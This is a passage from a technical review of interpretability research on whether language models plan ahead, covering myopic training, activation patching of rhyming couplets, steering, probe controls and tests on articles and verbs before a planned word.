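Korznikov and colleagues set a harder test for sparse autoencoders. They made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known features, about 20 at a time, with some features appearing much more often than others, as in real models. All four kinds of autoencoder they tested reconstructed the activations fairly well, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The autoencoders mainly recovered the most common features. If autoencoders for real models behave similarly, a search for planning features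 will often miss a plan to use a rare word, and failing to find a planning feature is weak evidence that the model had no plan.

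## Testing whether a computation was made for later use

Even if a probe can decode *night* at the line break and its score beats every baseline, we still don't know why the model computed the information the probe uses. The model may have computed it to predict the next token, or to help predict *night* later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) introduced the terms "breadcrumbs" for the first case and "pre-caching" for the second in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* An activation can look the same in both cases, so they compared models trained in two different ways.

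### How later errors train earlier positions

During training, a model predicts every token of a text. Its loss at a position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct next token. The training program then computes the gradient, which describes how the total loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, but we can imagine that each position *i* has its own copy and add up the effects:

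∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇ᵢℓⱼ

Here ℓⱼ is the loss at position *j*, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the copy of the weights at position *i*. The terms with *j* = *i* train the computation at a position to improve the prediction made there, while the terms with *j* > *i* train it to improve later predictions, which it can affect only through attention. When a model trains on a couplet, a poor prediction of the last word can therefore change what the model computes at the line break, eight tokens earlier.

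Myopic training removes the terms with *j* > *i*. Later positions still attend to earlier activations, but the program treats those activations as constants when it computes the gradient. The model can learn to use activations from the line break when it predicts the end of the line, but the loss on that prediction can't train it to compute anything at the line break for later use.

The myopia gap measures what this costs:

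myopia gap = lowest loss of any myopic model − lowest loss of any model

Experimenters can't find these minima exactly, so they train one model each way on the same data and subtract the losses. A gap near zero means breadcrumbs are enough for that architecture and kind of text.

Even when the gap is small, ordinary training could be giving up some accuracy on the current prediction for a slightly larger gain on later ones. To check, Wu and colleagues froze an ordinary model and trained a second one that attends to the first one's earlier activations and has to make only the current prediction. The second model's improvement over the first, which they call the local myopia bonus, estimates how much accuracy the ordinary model gives up on the current prediction to help with later tokens.

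### From sine waves to language

Wu and colleagues first built a task that a small transformer could hardly solve without pre-caching. At each position the model receives a random number *x* and a switch. The correct output is *x* if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers if it is on. A two-layer model can compute each sine in its first layer as the number arrives, then add up the last ten in its second. Without this preparation, it has to compute all ten sines in a single layer.

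When the switch was on 30 percent of the time, the ordinary model had a scaled loss of 0.003 and the myopic model 1.03, compared with 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. Even when the switch was on only 1 percent of the time, so that about 90 percent of the sines were never needed, the ordinary model still computed them in advance. A linear probe could read the current sine after the first layer. The probe could not have computed the sine from *x*, because *x* and sin(10*x*) have almost no linear relation.

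The benefit was much smaller on ordinary text. The table shows the losses of models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture, trained on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Present prediction only, using the ordinary model's earlier activations | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12 and the local bonus is 0.02. Access to earlier positions lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. It lowered the myopic model's loss by 1.93, or 94 percent as much, through breadcrumbs alone. The myopic model had slightly lower loss than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where little earlier information was available, and higher loss after that.

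Arithmetic depended on preparation far more. When the same architecture learned to multiply, the ordinary model correctly answered 99 percent of problems multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit number, compared with 26 percent for the myopic model. Wu and colleagues also padded the numbers with extra zeros, which gave the models more positions at which to compute but nothing new to predict. The ordinary model did better with the longer padding, while the myopic model's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers fell from 39 to 5 percent.

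To study scale, they took Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which had already been trained ordinarily, and trained them further, either ordinarily or myopically. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with model size. But the extra training covered only about 640 million tokens. A myopic version might have kept features it had learned for pre-caching, which would make the gap too small, or might not have adapted fully to the new rule, which would make it too large. The trend is good evidence that larger models rely more on gradients from later tokens, but the size of the gap at 2.8 billion parameters is uncertain.

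Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, studied the same trade-off by changing the architecture, training models of 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each token two positions, one to store information for later and one to predict the next token. The loss was 0.042 lower than a standard transformer's at the smallest size and 0.068 lower at the largest. Much of this improvement came from the extra computation, since a control with the same extra step, but without separating the two roles, came within about 0.02 of the new design's loss at every size. Preparing for later tokens seems to compete with predicting the next one, but only slightly, and the competition did not grow with model size over the range tested.

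### What the gap leaves open

The gap is an average over all tokens, so it provides little evidence about any particular representation. If preparing a rhyme lowered the loss on the last word of a couplet by 2, and such words made up one token in a thousand, this would add only 0.002 to the gap.

A large gap between ordinary and myopic models can also come from preparation that involves no choice of a future word. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, gave small models ten random tokens and then asked for the one that had most often followed the token "A". The natural solution is for one layer to mark every token that follows an "A" and a later layer to count the marked tokens. When the model makes a mark, the mark doesn't help it predict the next token, which is random. Ordinary models answered correctly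 at least 99 percent of the time and myopic ones about 76 percent. The marks are pre-caching, but they record past tokens, and the model can't determine the answer until it has seen all ten.

Blocking gradients may also make a model worse for reasons unrelated to preparation. When Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on children's stories, the ordinary models had a loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29. That gap is six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, although the four-layer models are far smaller. The two experiments differed in their texts, the length of training and where they cut the gradient. Wu and colleagues cut it before the model turns earlier activations into keys and values, so later losses can still train that step. Rofin and colleagues describe a cut after that step, which may prevent a model from learning to attend to earlier tokens properly. Their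 myopic model trained on the board game Othello also trained less stably than the ordinary one.

Other ways of cutting gradients also raise the loss. The experiments in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) block gradients between groups of layers but not between positions. For one design with 125 million parameters, the paper reports that the loss rose by 0.046 with two groups and by 0.132 with four. These increases are comparable to the gap of 0.12 for GPT-2, so that gap can't be attributed to lost preparation without further checks.

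### The myopic model as a negative control

Researchers can learn more from a myopic model by probing it than by only comparing its loss. They would train two models with the same architecture, data and starting weights, one of them myopically, and run the same probe on the same human-written couplets. If the probe can read a later word from the myopic model, the model did not learn to represent that information because it helped later predictions. If the probe is right 35 percent of the time on the ordinary model and 34 percent on the myopic one, its success is almost no evidence of pre-caching. If the figures were 35 and 22 percent, pre-caching could explain the difference, but the myopic model might also just be less well trained overall.

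The researchers could separate these by comparing the myopic model with an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary model that has the same loss. They could also probe for properties that need no preparation. In the children's stories, Rofin and colleagues found that probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model, so the myopic model's much higher loss did not mean that it represented every property worse.

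What Rofin and colleagues call circuit sharing complicates this control. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, a feature that helps the current prediction at one position may also appear at positions where it doesn't. For squares of the Othello board that did not affect the next legal move, they estimated that circuit sharing contributed more to the model's representation than pre-caching did. A feature that doesn't help the current prediction at the line break may therefore result from circuit sharing, rather than being a breadcrumb or pre-cached for the rhyme.

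The myopic control tests why a representation arose rather than what it does, so a myopic model could still plan. In the line "and hoped that dawn would end the night", the writer may have chosen *dawn* because it leads to *night*. A model that expects *night* just before *dawn* can therefore predict *dawn* better. Because this improves the prediction of the very next token, myopic training reinforces it, and the model could in principle learn backward planning this way. But it can't learn from later losses to store *night* at the line break, where the next token is only *and*.

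Model size is the main practical obstacle. The largest model that Wu and colleagues trained myopically from scratch had 124 million parameters, while Ma and Rui found a causally active line break only in a model with 27 billion.

For a finished model, Rofin and colleagues offer a cheaper test. They erase one feature at one position, keep the following text fixed, and measure how much the model's predictions change:

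*Q* = total change in later predictions / change in the next prediction

A high *Q* suggests that a feature mainly serves later tokens. They calculated *Q* for 14,565 features of Gemma 2 2B, then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. High-*Q* features contributed less to these maps than low-*Q* features. This supports breadcrumbs as the explanation for results like those of Pal and colleagues, who decoded the next few tokens of ordinary text from activations. It is weaker evidence about couplets, because a feature that is active only before a rhyme would have little influence on maps trained on general text. *Q* also describes what a feature does in the finished model, which may not be why it arose during training.

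### When training supplies the previous words

Ordinary training may do little to make a model look ahead, even when no gradients are removed. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct previous ones, a procedure called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that these previous tokens can reveal the answer.

Their example is a network of separate paths that all leave from one start. Suppose one path runs from the start through A and B to the goal, and another runs through C and D to a dead end. The model is given a shuffled list of links and has to write the path to the goal. Once training has supplied A, the model can find B by looking up the link that leaves A, without considering the goal. Only the choice between A and C requires looking ahead. After the model has learned the shortcut, the later tokens have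 almost no loss and contribute almost no gradient, so only that first choice is left to train the model to look ahead.

Models trained this way, including a pretrained GPT-2 Large, chose the first step at random, so with *d* paths they were right about 1/*d* of the time, even after fitting 200,000 training examples perfectly. When the experimenters supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end. Training them to write the path backwards from the goal raised accuracy sharply, so the architecture could represent a solution. Replacing the supplied tokens with uninformative ones during training also worked, but only on some of the easier networks.

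Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same failure affects story-writing, where a writer may need to settle the backstory before describing the conflict, but they did not test this. Frydenlund's *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) showed that small changes to the training input can prevent the original failure. Models still could not learn the standard task, even with nine nodes, but they learned it under teacher forcing when some of the previous tokens were hidden or replaced. These solutions worked less well as the networks grew. Frydenlund attributes the failure less to the shortcut than to the lack of easier subtasks from which a model could learn the whole search. Ordinary text probably offers many such subtasks, so the path-finding result shows that teacher forcing can remove the pressure to plan, but not that it usually does.

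### Training on several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction restores some of that pressure. The model has *k* output heads, and each predicts a token at a different distance from the same activation. The training loss at position *t* is the average over the heads:

ℓₜ = −(1/*k*) Σₘ log *p*ₘ(*x*ₜ₊ₘ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

Here *m* runs from 1 to *k*, and *p*ₘ is the probability from the head that predicts *m* tokens ahead. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models this way but used only the first head to write answers. On networks with two paths, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50 to 100 percent. Predicting seven tokens raised accuracy on 3-SAT, a logic problem, from 10.4 to 87.5 percent, but on an arithmetic puzzle only from 60.3 to 64.9 percent.

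Removing the shortcut does not fully explain the improvement. Huang and colleagues also used trees that branch at every step, so that the previous node never determines the next. Ordinary models got better at these trees with more data, but multi-token models still did better in most settings. In a simplified two-layer model, training the second head led the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer then found the node leading to it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared the two objectives using mutual information and found that multi-token training made models only modestly less myopic.

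Multi-token training also changes what a probe's success means. If a model is trained to predict the next two tokens at once, its activation will contain information about the second because the loss at that position includes the error in predicting it. Recovering that token with a probe is then not evidence of pre-caching, because a myopic version of the model would contain the same information. Researchers studying such a model should probe for tokens further ahead than its prediction heads cover.

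Many developers follow the initial training with reinforcement learning, which does not use teacher forcing. The model continues from its own tokens, and a reward for the finished answer can reinforce early tokens as well as late ones. Blocking gradients through attention would not stop this, so a myopic control would also have to limit which tokens each reward can reinforce. The experiments on myopic and multi-token training all used fixed texts or puzzles with known answers, so they do not show how much reinforcement learning adds to lookahead.

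## Patching the supposed plan

A myopic control does not show whether a finished model uses a representation. Researchers test this by changing the representation and seeing what the model writes. Ma and Rui did this with activation patching in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families as the models completed couplets.

### The procedure

The experimenter needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue. In one of Ma and Rui's pairs, the first lines are "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". The prompt that supplies the activation is the donor, and the one that receives it is the recipient. With *fear* as the donor, the experiment has three steps:

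1. Patch the donor's activation into the recipient's run at one position and one layer.
2. Have the model sample many second lines, and count how many rhyme with *fear*.
3. Sample as many second lines without the patch, and count how many rhyme with *fear* anyway.

The effect is the rate at which patched lines rhyme with *fear* minus the rate for unpatched lines. If 60 of 100 patched lines and 4 of 100 unpatched lines rhyme with it, the effect is 56 percentage points. The experimenter then repeats the procedure at other layers and positions.

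The choice of layer affects what a result means. After a patch at layer 33, later tokens receive the donor's information from the patched position in the layers above, but in the layers below they still receive information from the recipient's original activations.

### Fourteen models and one exception

Ma and Rui first trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others. In the largest model of each family, probes at the rhymed word and at the line break predicted the final word much better than probes at the first few tokens of the second line, although those tokens are closer to the final word. The gap between the line break and the first token was clearly above zero in every Gemma-3 model and in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but it could have been zero in Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. In ordinary text, the same kind of probe showed no comparable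 pattern, and accuracy fell steadily with distance from the predicted word.

The patching experiments used five pairs of prompts, with the second line sampled 20 times per pair. The table shows how often the second line took the donor's rhyme when every layer was patched at one position.

| Model | Patch at the rhymed word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 percent | 7 percent |
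| Qwen3-14B | 63 percent | 7 percent |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 percent | 1 percent |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 percent | 0 percent |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 percent | 67 percent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 percent | 2 percent |

Patching at the line break had a large effect in only one of the 14 models, Gemma-3-27B. When Ma and Rui patched that model one layer at a time, patches at the rhymed word changed the rhyme in the early layers but lost their effect around layer 30. At about the same depth, patches at the line break began to work, and their effect peaked at 63 percent at layer 33 (95 percent interval 48 to 78). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patches at the line break had almost no effect at any layer, while patches at the rhymed word kept working throughout. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three models, so a successful probe did not predict whether a patch there would work.

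They then looked for the attention heads that move information about the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attends from the line break to the rhymed word. The top three direct 95 to 99 percent of their attention to that word. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, but replacing the outputs of the top five together produced the donor's rhyme in 46 percent of lines.

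A stricter version, called path patching, isolates the route from the rhymed word through these heads. The experimenter first runs the recipient with only the rhymed word's activation replaced and records the heads' outputs at the line break. The experimenter then runs the original prompt and inserts only those outputs. With the same five heads, this produced the donor's rhyme in 57 percent of lines, about 90 percent of the effect of replacing the whole activation at layer 33.

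### How much five pairs can show

The result for Gemma-3-27B is convincing for the couplets tested. At layer 33 the patch worked in at least 40 percent of lines for every pair. Patching all layers worked in 67 percent, a figure that does not depend on choosing the best layer. Ma and Rui also repeated the experiment with steering vectors built from 100 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds, and again found that influence moved to the line break around layer 30.

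We are less certain how well the size of the effect generalises, because the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent. If we count each of the five pairs once, even a result in the same direction for every pair gives a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or about 0.063. Fifty pairs with a similar spread would give an interval of about 6 percentage points either way, even with a few samples from each.

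Ordinary text lacks both the cue and the rhyming task. A closer control would put the same first line in a prompt that asks for prose, which keeps the cue and removes only the task. If a probe trained on couplets could still decode the sound of *fright* at the line break, the model would be storing that sound there whether or not there was a rhyme to plan.

Ma and Rui also write that only Gemma-3-27B has an interval for the line break that excludes zero, but the interval for a rate of 7 in 100 runs from 3 to 14 percent, which also excludes zero. It would be more useful to compare the small rates in the Qwen3 models with how often an unpatched model produces the donor's rhyme by accident, but they don't report that rate. One of their donors ends in *night*, which has a very common rhyme sound. Qwen3-0.6B followed the donor in only 1 percent of lines even after a patch at the rhymed word, so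 its 7 percent at the line break is probably accidental. It is harder to tell whether Qwen3-14B's rate is accidental too.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) included this baseline in a similar experiment on Gemma 2 2B. The prompts were four-line poems cut off before the last line, and each donor differed from its recipient only in the word to be rhymed. With every layer patched at the line break, 11 of 1,260 lines took the donor's rhyme, compared with 4 without the patch. That difference could easily be chance. The unpatched model produced the expected rhyme in 357 lines, so if the activations at the line break determined the rhyme, patching them could have switched hundreds of lines to the donor's rhyme.

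In this small model, the activations at the line break carried information about the rhymed word. They differed between donor and recipient, and 33 patched lines opened with the donor's word, compared with 4 unpatched lines. This information influenced the next token but had no detectable effect on the rhyme about six words later.

### Changing the cue

In most of the 14 models, only the patch at the rhymed word had a clear effect, and this effect is not evidence of a plan. Overwriting *fright* with *fear* in an early layer is almost the same as editing the prompt. In Ma and Rui's example of a successful patch on this pair, at layer 1, the new line is "and hoped that someone would appear". A model that improvises would also write such a line, because it would get the sound of *fear* from the patched position when it reached the end of the line.

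The patch therefore shows that the rhyme depends on the word to be rhymed with, which changing that word in the prompt would also show. It doesn't rule out a plan, since in later layers the activation at *fright* could hold a rhyme the model has already chosen as well as the word to be rhymed with. The same ambiguity affects steering at the rhymed word, where Maar and colleagues could steer all the models they tested.

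To separate a plan from the cue, the experimenter has to change one and leave the other alone. A patch at the line break comes closer to doing this, because *fright* stays in place and later tokens can still attend to it.

### A chosen word or a copied sound

Even at the line break, a patch may only be replacing a second copy of the cue. This seems to be the case for the five heads in Gemma-3-27B, which Ma and Rui selected because they attend to the rhymed word. Copying from that word is enough to explain their effect. Patching the MLPs at the line break never changed the rhyme. If those MLPs had used the sound to choose a particular word, we might expect patching their outputs to transfer that word. But the model could also have chosen a word earlier, at *fright*, and the heads could have copied that choice. Any rhyme with the donor's first line counted as a success, so the results don't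 show whether the heads copied the sound or a word the model had already chosen.

The evidence that a model plans a specific word is better for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its features for *rabbit*, it ended the line with *habit* instead. The two words rhyme, so a change of sound can't explain the result. The team also injected features for a new final word in 25 poems, and Jacopin reports that the model ended its line with that word in 70 percent of cases. No comparable result exists for Gemma-3-27B, where steering between *night* and *light* had a weaker effect and may also have changed the topic.

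Patching could test this directly with donors that share the recipient's rhyme sound but end on a different word. Suppose the recipient usually ends on *night*, and the experimenter uses three kinds of donor.

| Donor | Line break holds only the sound | Line break holds the sound and topic | Line break holds a chosen word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sound | New rhyme | New rhyme | New rhyme |
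| Same sound, different topic, usually ends on *light* | No change | More *light* | More *light* |
| Same sound, same topic, usually ends on *light* | No change | No change | More *light* |

Donors that match the recipient in both sound and topic are the hardest to find. The experimenter can keep the first line identical in both prompts and put a different couplet before it in each. If the donor's earlier couplet ends on *night*, a model that avoids repeating itself may end the new one on *light*. The recipient's earlier couplet would use neither word. The experimenter should keep only donors that end on *light* in, say, 80 percent of samples, because a donor that ends on *night* and *light* equally often has no settled choice to transfer. The patch might also carry a tendency to avoid *night*, but that tendency should make *bright* and *sight* more likely as well as *light*.

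The result is easiest to compare across donors as a share of the largest possible change:

transfer = (patched rate − unpatched rate) / (donor's own rate − unpatched rate)

All three rates measure how often the donor's usual outcome occurs. If the recipient ends on *light* 10 percent of the time, the donor 90 percent, and the patched recipient 50 percent, the transfer is 0.5. Donors with a different sound show how much the line break can transfer at all. If they gave a transfer of 0.65 and the fully matched donors gave 0.03, the line break would hold the sound and little or nothing of a chosen word. If both kinds of donor gave about 0.65, it would hold the word.

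### Controls

A patch can fail or succeed for reasons unrelated to the rhyme, and each control tests for one of them.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | The model produces the donor's rhyme by accident | Jacopin, at the line break |
| The recipient's own activation | The program changes something it shouldn't | Jacopin, at the line break |
| A donor with the recipient's rhyme | Any foreign activation disturbs the rhyme | Jacopin, at the line break |
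| A vector of zeros | Damage alone produces the donor's rhyme | Ma and Rui, at the rhymed word only |
| An unrelated sentence as donor | Any natural activation produces the donor's rhyme | Ma and Rui, at the rhymed word only |
| Randomly chosen heads | Any few heads would do | Ma and Rui, at the line break |

Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the rhymed word with zeros, and separately with one from a sentence about sunny weather and singing birds. In both cases, the model almost never produced the donor's rhyme. These controls are fairly easy to pass, because neither replacement was likely to produce a rhyme with *fear*, whether or not the model had a plan. Ma and Rui also didn't run the controls at the line break, where they are needed to support the claim about planning.

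A donor with the same rhyme as the recipient is more informative because it supplies a realistic line break but should not change the rhyme. In Jacopin's experiment, the number of correct rhymes fell from 136 to 114 out of 420 lines, a drop small enough to be chance. Patching a prompt with its own activation changed nothing, as expected. Another check at a position where donor and recipient are identical had revealed a fault in an earlier version of the program.

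Patching random heads, or heads that attend to the comma instead of the rhymed word, never redirected the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B. This shows that the effect is specific to the five heads, but not whether they carry information about a word or a sound.

A patch can change the model's output substantially without making it produce the target rhyme. In an appendix to *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), a full patch at the last token of the prompt, a line break, lowered the raw score (logit) of the model's preferred word by 9.72. If the other words' scores stayed the same, that would make the word about 17,000 times less likely relative to any other. Yet the model never produced the target rhyme. A researcher who measured only how much the output changed would have counted this patch as a success. The paper's first version called the line break the planning site,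 but a July 2026 note corrects this because later tests found that it had no effect on the rhyme.

The way successes are counted can also mislead. When Jacopin steered Gemma 2 2B at the line break towards *around*, the model opened 703 of 720 lines with that word. Lines ending in a rhyme for *around* rose from 21 to 38, but some of them just repeated the word they had started with. When lines containing *around* before the end were excluded, steering lowered the count from 20 to 4. Experimenters should therefore report how often the final word changes in lines that don't already contain the inserted word, and how often the recipient's own rhyme survives.

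Ma and Rui's prompts avoid part of this problem because they already include the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". The patch could not have worked by changing those words, but it could still have worked by changing later ones.

### States the model never produces

Patching is informative only if the altered model works roughly as it normally does. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention breaks this condition. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, including the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Patching the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but if it activates a pathway that the model never uses in normal runs, the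 expected output can appear for the wrong reason.

Copying a whole activation avoids mixing within one position, but the positions may still conflict with each other. After the patch, the first line ends in *fright* and the activation at the line break carries *fear*, a combination that no ordinary prompt produces.

Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) tested how often such mismatches matter. For each successful patch, they forced the neurons in later MLPs back into their range in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. In four unmodified models, none of the successful whole-activation patches depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. They then checked the method by planting hidden pathways in the same models. It caught 80 to 94 percent of false successes when the pathway pushed neurons out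 of range, but at most 2.6 percent when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

This makes an obvious malfunction unlikely for whole-activation patches. But the tasks required predicting only the next token, such as *is* or *are*, and the test covered MLPs at the final position of the prompt. Nobody has applied the test to a rhyme that comes several words after the patch.

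### When a part does more than the whole

Researchers often copy only one direction of an activation, hoping to isolate the plan from everything else. This introduces another kind of false positive, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes. Let *d*₁ be a direction that differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers, and *d*₂ one that would affect the output but is the same in both prompts. Neither explains why the model behaves differently on the two prompts. Now copy the combined direction

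*v* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/√2

If the donor and recipient differ by 4 along *d*₁ and by 0 along *d*₂, the patch moves the activation by 2 along each. The movement along *d*₂ changes the output, so *v* looks like the place where the model stores the answer. Patching the whole activation would move it by 4 along *d*₁ and 0 along *d*₂, and the output would not change.

In 2024, other researchers disputed both this interpretation and how often such cases arise in practice. Liu and Chen provide some support for each side. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until copying it produces the wanted answer. In models with easily detectable hidden pathways, 81 to 100 percent of the search's successes on a pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. They also trained directions in unmodified models after excluding the most obvious ones. In Pythia-6.9B, none of 2,232 successes showed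 signs of a hidden pathway, but in Qwen2.5-7B about 30 percent of successes on verb agreement did. A trained search will therefore use a hidden pathway if one exists, but many models may have few of them.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a simple check, which is to compare the effect of patching one direction with the effect of patching the whole activation. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if one direction moves the output by 3 and the whole activation moves it by 1, the rest must move it by −2. In one of the paper's examples, a trained direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer about three times as far as the whole activation. Changing only the training objective removed most of the excess, so the excess came largely from the method and was not evidence of a cleaner representation.

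The five heads in Gemma-3-27B pass this check, since their 57 percent is below the 63 percent for the whole activation. Steering at the line break does not clearly pass, because Ma and Rui got the target rhyme in 85 to 95 percent of lines with a vector scaled up to 1.5 times its size. They used different prompts for steering and patching, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the higher steering rate shouldn't count as stronger evidence of a plan.

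### Backup routes and normal use

Patching and ablation (removing a component) can also miss an effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer made another contribute more, which made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this self-repair as the difference between the expected and actual change. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

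Some of this apparent repair may have another cause. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that certain heads already counteract others in the intact model. Removing a head then also weakens the response that counteracts it, so the output falls less than expected even without a backup taking over. Under either explanation, the change in output understates the removed part's contribution.

The model has an obvious backup source for the rhyme, because the rhymed word stays in the prompt. In Gemma-3-27B, Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the rhymed word, to the line break or to both. The model still rhymed well when it could attend to either one, but rhymed badly when both were blocked. Since the line break helped even when the rhymed word was blocked, it had presumably received information about the rhyme before the block took effect.

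In their conclusion, Ma and Rui question whether the model reads the rhyme from the line break in normal runs, since the information there may have an effect only when an experimenter inserts it. This experiment blocks attention and inserts nothing, so it shows that Gemma-3-27B can use information that the model itself stored at the line break. The model can also rhyme without that information, and we don't know how much each source contributes when both are available.

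Backup also makes the null results harder to interpret. When a patch at Llama-3.1-70B's line break fails, later tokens may be unable to use the rhyme information there, or they may get it from the original rhymed word instead. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by patching the line break while blocking attention from the second line to the rhymed word. If the second line then rhymed with the donor's word, the line break would hold a usable copy of the rhyme that the model doesn't normally use. The unpatched comparison would need the same block, because blocking attention may make the model rhyme less often.

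## Testing whether the plan shapes the words before it

Most of the patching experiments counted only final rhymes, so they couldn't distinguish a planned word from a stored sound that the model matches at the end of the line. If the model chooses the last word only when it reaches the end, there is no reason for the earlier words to change. So if changing a supposed plan also changes the middle of the line to lead to the new ending, the model must have chosen that ending earlier.

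Lindsey and colleagues saw a change of this kind when they suppressed the *rabbit* features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model normally continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", but with the features suppressed it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle words suit the ending in both lines, since "like a starving habit" and "a powerful rabbit" would both be odd.

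A change in the middle words is weak evidence by itself. A language model writes each word from the ones before it, so almost any disturbance that alters an early word will produce a different line. The test has to show that the new words favour the new ending, which takes four steps:

1. Let the model complete the couplet normally.
2. Change the supposed plan and have the model complete the same couplet again.
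3. Remove the last word from both second lines.
4. Give each shortened line to a model, without the first line and without the intervention, and compare how likely the new ending is.

The first line and the intervention have to go in step 4 because either could supply the ending on its own. If *w* is the new ending, *m* the original words before it, and *m*′ the words written under the intervention, then

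gain = log P(*w* | *m*′) − log P(*w* | *m*)

Suppose *light* has a probability of 2 percent after the original words and 20 percent after the new ones. The gain in log probability is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the model chooses its rhyme only at the end, the gain should average about zero.

### One word ahead

The shortest version of the test examines only the word just before the planned one. Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected noun took *a* in 353 cases and *an* in 105. All the Qwen3 models they tested usually wrote *a* where it was right. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters wrote *a* everywhere, and only those with at least 14 billion got more than 80 percent of the *an* cases right. The *an* cases are therefore the informative ones, because a model that ignores the coming noun will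 write *a* by default.

To find the supposed plans, they used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that reproduce the output of an MLP through many features, few of them active at once. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at *is* and either promoted the expected noun or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

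Zeroing the features hurt the models' predictions only in the *an* cases. Boosting them made *an* much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often got *an* wrong, but had little effect on *a*. As a control, Hanna and Ameisen did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen features active at the same position. Zeroing these random features occasionally hurt predictions, but boosting them did not help.

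Another control tested whether boosting the planning features directly raises the article's score, which could happen if the vector for *accountant* resembles the vector for *an*. Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while freezing all the others, leaving only this direct route. The effects were much weaker, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence on the article must therefore pass through later features, including some that specifically promote *an*.

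Neither control rules out the possibility that the topic, rather than a plan, promotes *an*. The features labelled *accountant* also respond to accounting in ordinary text, so a prompt about financial records would probably activate them whatever noun came next. If the phrase "an accountant" is common in such text, the topic alone could promote *an*. A fairer test would compare prompts about the same work, some leading the model to write *accountant* and others *bookkeeper*. If the same features are equally active and promote *an* in both cases, they represent the topic.

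The *is*/*are* task is less open to this objection, because the model must work out the number that follows. On 360 questions about animals, the models with at least 8 billion parameters always wrote *is* when the answer was 1. Removing and boosting the number's features changed the verb in these cases much as it had changed the article.

An experiment by Maar and colleagues gives a reason to be cautious about evidence from verbs. On their questions about lost keys, steering from 1 towards 3 made Gemma3 27B write *are* instead of *is* in 52.8 percent of cases, but it never changed the number to 3. If one representation of the answer controlled both words, we would expect the number to change at least sometimes. The model may have recomputed the number from the question after writing the verb. Even so, the result suggests that the steering vector mostly encoded the difference between singular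 and plural.

They also tested articles in all 23 of their models, using pairs of nouns such as *elephant* and *whale*. For each noun, they averaged the activations from 13 questions that suggested it, then added the difference between the two averages to the activations at one token of a new question. Steering towards *whale* made *a* more common and *an* less common, and steering towards *elephant* did the opposite. The noun itself changed less reliably. On questions that strongly suggested one noun, steering towards the other noun produced it far less often than questions written for it did.

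Every pair joined a noun that takes *an* with one that takes *a*, so the steering vector may carry the article as well as the noun. The noun could then follow from the article, since *elephant* doesn't fit after *a*. Steering between *elephant* and *owl*, which both take *an*, would show whether the vector can change the noun when the article stays the same. Maar and colleagues did run a control of this kind on the keys, when they supplied *is* without steering.

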